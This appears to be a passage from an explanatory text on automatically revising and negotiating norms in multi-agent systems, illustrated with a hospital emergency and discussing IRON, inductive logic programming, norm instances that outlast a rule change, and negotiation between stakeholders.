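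Revision can also start from examples of what the norms should allow or forbid. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that Corapi and co-authors (2011) refine norms by inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules from which given examples follow. A hospital could supply one example of a physician rightly informing an unconscious patient's family and another of a physician wrongly informing a newspaper. The program would then search for a change to the rules that allows the first disclosure and forbids the second.

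This approach can use examples that staff make up, so it can be applied before a disaster happens. However, according to Dell'Anna and colleagues, it assumes that norms and goals are expressed in the same language. For example, "the physician informs the family" can appear in both a norm and a goal, but "fewer patients die" is not an act that a norm can require of one physician.

A system can even start with no norms and add them after something goes wrong. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, describe a program called IRON that does this at a simulated road junction. When two cars collide, IRON picks one and forbids what that car did whenever a driver sees the same situation its driver could see just before the crash. It might, for example, forbid driving on when there is a car to the left and nothing in front or to the right.

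One crash is weak evidence for a rule, so IRON keeps testing each norm on two measures. A norm is *effective* if agents who obey it avoid collisions, and *necessary* if agents who break it cause collisions. IRON withdraws norms that score too low on either measure. The necessity test prevents over-regulation by removing rules that agents can break without harm. An earlier program combined the two measures into one score, so a useless but harmless rule could survive.

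IRON updates the necessity of a norm after each step as follows:

new necessity = (1 − β) × old necessity + β × r

Here β is the learning rate, and r is the weighted share of violations that caused harm. Suppose the rule about confirming patients' identities has a necessity of 0.50 and β is 0.1. Ten physicians break the rule, and two of them open the wrong record. If harmful and harmless violations count equally, r is 0.2 and the necessity falls to 0.47. If a harmful violation counts ten times as much, r is 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71 and the necessity rises to 0.52. The same ten violations can therefore raise or lower the rule's necessity, depending on how heavily the designer weights harmful ones.

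IRON also merges norms when it has enough evidence. If it has separate rules for giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines, and all three perform well, it replaces them with one rule for emergency vehicles. It can reverse the merger if the general rule performs badly. Morales and colleagues report that its sets of norms were 30% to 70% more compact than the earlier program's, and that IRON still worked when half of each agent's decisions might break a norm.

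### What an emergency may not supply

These methods need evidence that a hospital may not have during an emergency. Each revision in the motorway experiments used 1,500 traces, but a hospital might receive thirty patients in one night. It may also take the hospital weeks to learn whether an outcome was good, for instance if it discovers a disclosure only when a family complains.

Experimenting also takes time. If a sanction is revised six times, the staff have to learn about each change and the hospital has to observe how they respond to it. In an emergency that lasts three days, most physicians would probably not notice that the fine had changed.

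The largest obstacle is the harm that mistakes can cause. IRON learns from collisions, which do no damage in a simulator, and it can assess whether a norm is necessary only if people sometimes break it. A hospital should not wait until a patient receives the wrong blood to forbid transfusions without an identity check. Even data-driven revision, which can use old records, was wrong about 41% of journeys when the vehicles had driven without a norm.

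Accuracy also counts every error equally, although delaying an operation is usually worse than allowing a needless look at a record. Dell’Anna and colleagues note that a designer can replace accuracy with a measure that reflects how bad each type of error is. Suppose the first of two candidate norms wrongly blocks two treatments and allows ten needless looks, while the second blocks five treatments and allows two needless looks. The second produces fewer errors, seven against twelve. But if a blocked treatment counts as ten times as bad as a needless look, the weighted total is 30 for the first norm and 52 for the second, so the hospital should choose the first.

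Hospitals could therefore use these methods mainly between emergencies. Staff could record what happened in a real disaster or a drill, label the results and use a program to suggest changes to the norms. They could then check each suggestion against the requirements. Hospitals could also try a looser norm in a drill without endangering patients, although people may behave differently when they know that no lives are at risk.

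### Duties already in force when the norms change

Even a well-chosen revision can cause trouble if it takes effect during a task. A norm such as "physicians must operate in an emergency" creates a separate duty for each surgeon and patient. When the hospital changes the norm, it must also decide what happens to the duties already created.

Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer (2010) describe a programming language for norms. Its conditional norms create particular obligations and prohibitions, called instances. The language has rules for changing both norms and instances while the system is running, and it automatically updates the instances when their norm changes.

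Automatic updating is convenient but can be unfair. Suppose physicians who override the record system must file a report by the end of their shift. A physician overrides the system to open a record at 14:00 and plans to report it before leaving at 20:00. At 16:00, the hospital changes the deadline to one hour after the override. If the program applies the new deadline to the existing duty, the report is already an hour overdue, although the physician has done nothing wrong. To avoid this, the hospital could keep the old deadline for earlier overrides or count the hour from the time of the change.

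The end of an emergency raises a more serious version of the problem. Suppose the hospital lifts its emergency rules at 18:00, when several things are still under way:

- A surgeon is in the middle of an operation. The duty to operate should last until the operation is over, even though the norm no longer creates new duties.
- An outside physician has read patients' records. The ban on disclosing them should continue after the physician's credentials expire.
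- Another outside physician was about to open the record of a patient whom somebody else is treating. This permission should end at once.

No single policy gives all three results. If the program cancels every instance together with its norm, the surgeon no longer has a duty to finish, but if it keeps every instance, outside physicians can go on opening records. The hospital has to specify what happens to each norm's instances, preferably when it writes the emergency rule.

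A change to a norm can also affect the past. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which ends a norm for the future, from annulment, which can also remove its earlier effects. If the hospital abrogates its permission to inform families, yesterday's phone calls remain permitted. If it annuls the permission because the official who declared the emergency had no authority to do so, those calls may become violations. In *KONT* and *Desen*, satisfied and violated are final states, so a program built on them would need an additional way to record that a later decision, such as the retroactive waiver in Hawaii, changed the status of an act.

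### Negotiating what counts as a good outcome

Data-driven revision treats the labels on its traces as correct, but people may disagree about them. Suppose an outside physician saves a patient after reading the patient's entire record, including psychiatric notes irrelevant to the treatment. The head of surgery may call this a good outcome and the privacy officer a bad one. More data will not settle the disagreement, because the two already agree on what happened.

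They could instead negotiate over the norms. Each party starts from the values it wants to promote, such as patient safety or privacy, and proposes changes to the specification. The other party accepts the proposal or answers with a different one. Suppose they are discussing what outside physicians may see in an emergency, and each party rates four options from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented:

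| Option | Head of surgery (patient safety) | Privacy officer (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Any record, without conditions | 10 | 2 |
| Records of patients they treat, with a ban on disclosure | 8 | 7 |
| Any record, if a staff physician approves each request | 6 | 6 |
| No records, only oral summaries from staff | 3 | 10 |

Both parties prefer the second option to the third, so they can discard the third without settling how safety compares with privacy. The other three options involve a trade-off between the two. The head of surgery would probably first propose unrestricted access, and the privacy officer oral summaries. If neither side can impose its favourite, the second option is a natural compromise because each side loses only two or three points by accepting it.

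Ratings like these are more useful than a single score for the whole hospital because they show what each party gives up, but they also give each party a reason to exaggerate. A privacy officer who rates every option except the last at zero makes the compromise look worthless and may obtain a stricter rule. Requiring the parties to explain which value a proposed norm promotes, and how, helps because the other side can then challenge a claim it does not believe.

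A negotiated specification can still clash with an older rule that both parties have forgotten, so the hospital should check it like any other.

Negotiation also takes time and requires the parties to be present. Physicians cannot bargain with the privacy officer while a patient is bleeding, and an unconscious patient cannot bargain at all. The hospital would have to hold the negotiation beforehand and include someone who speaks for patients. That person would have to represent patients who disagree, since some would want their families to know everything and others would want them to know nothing.
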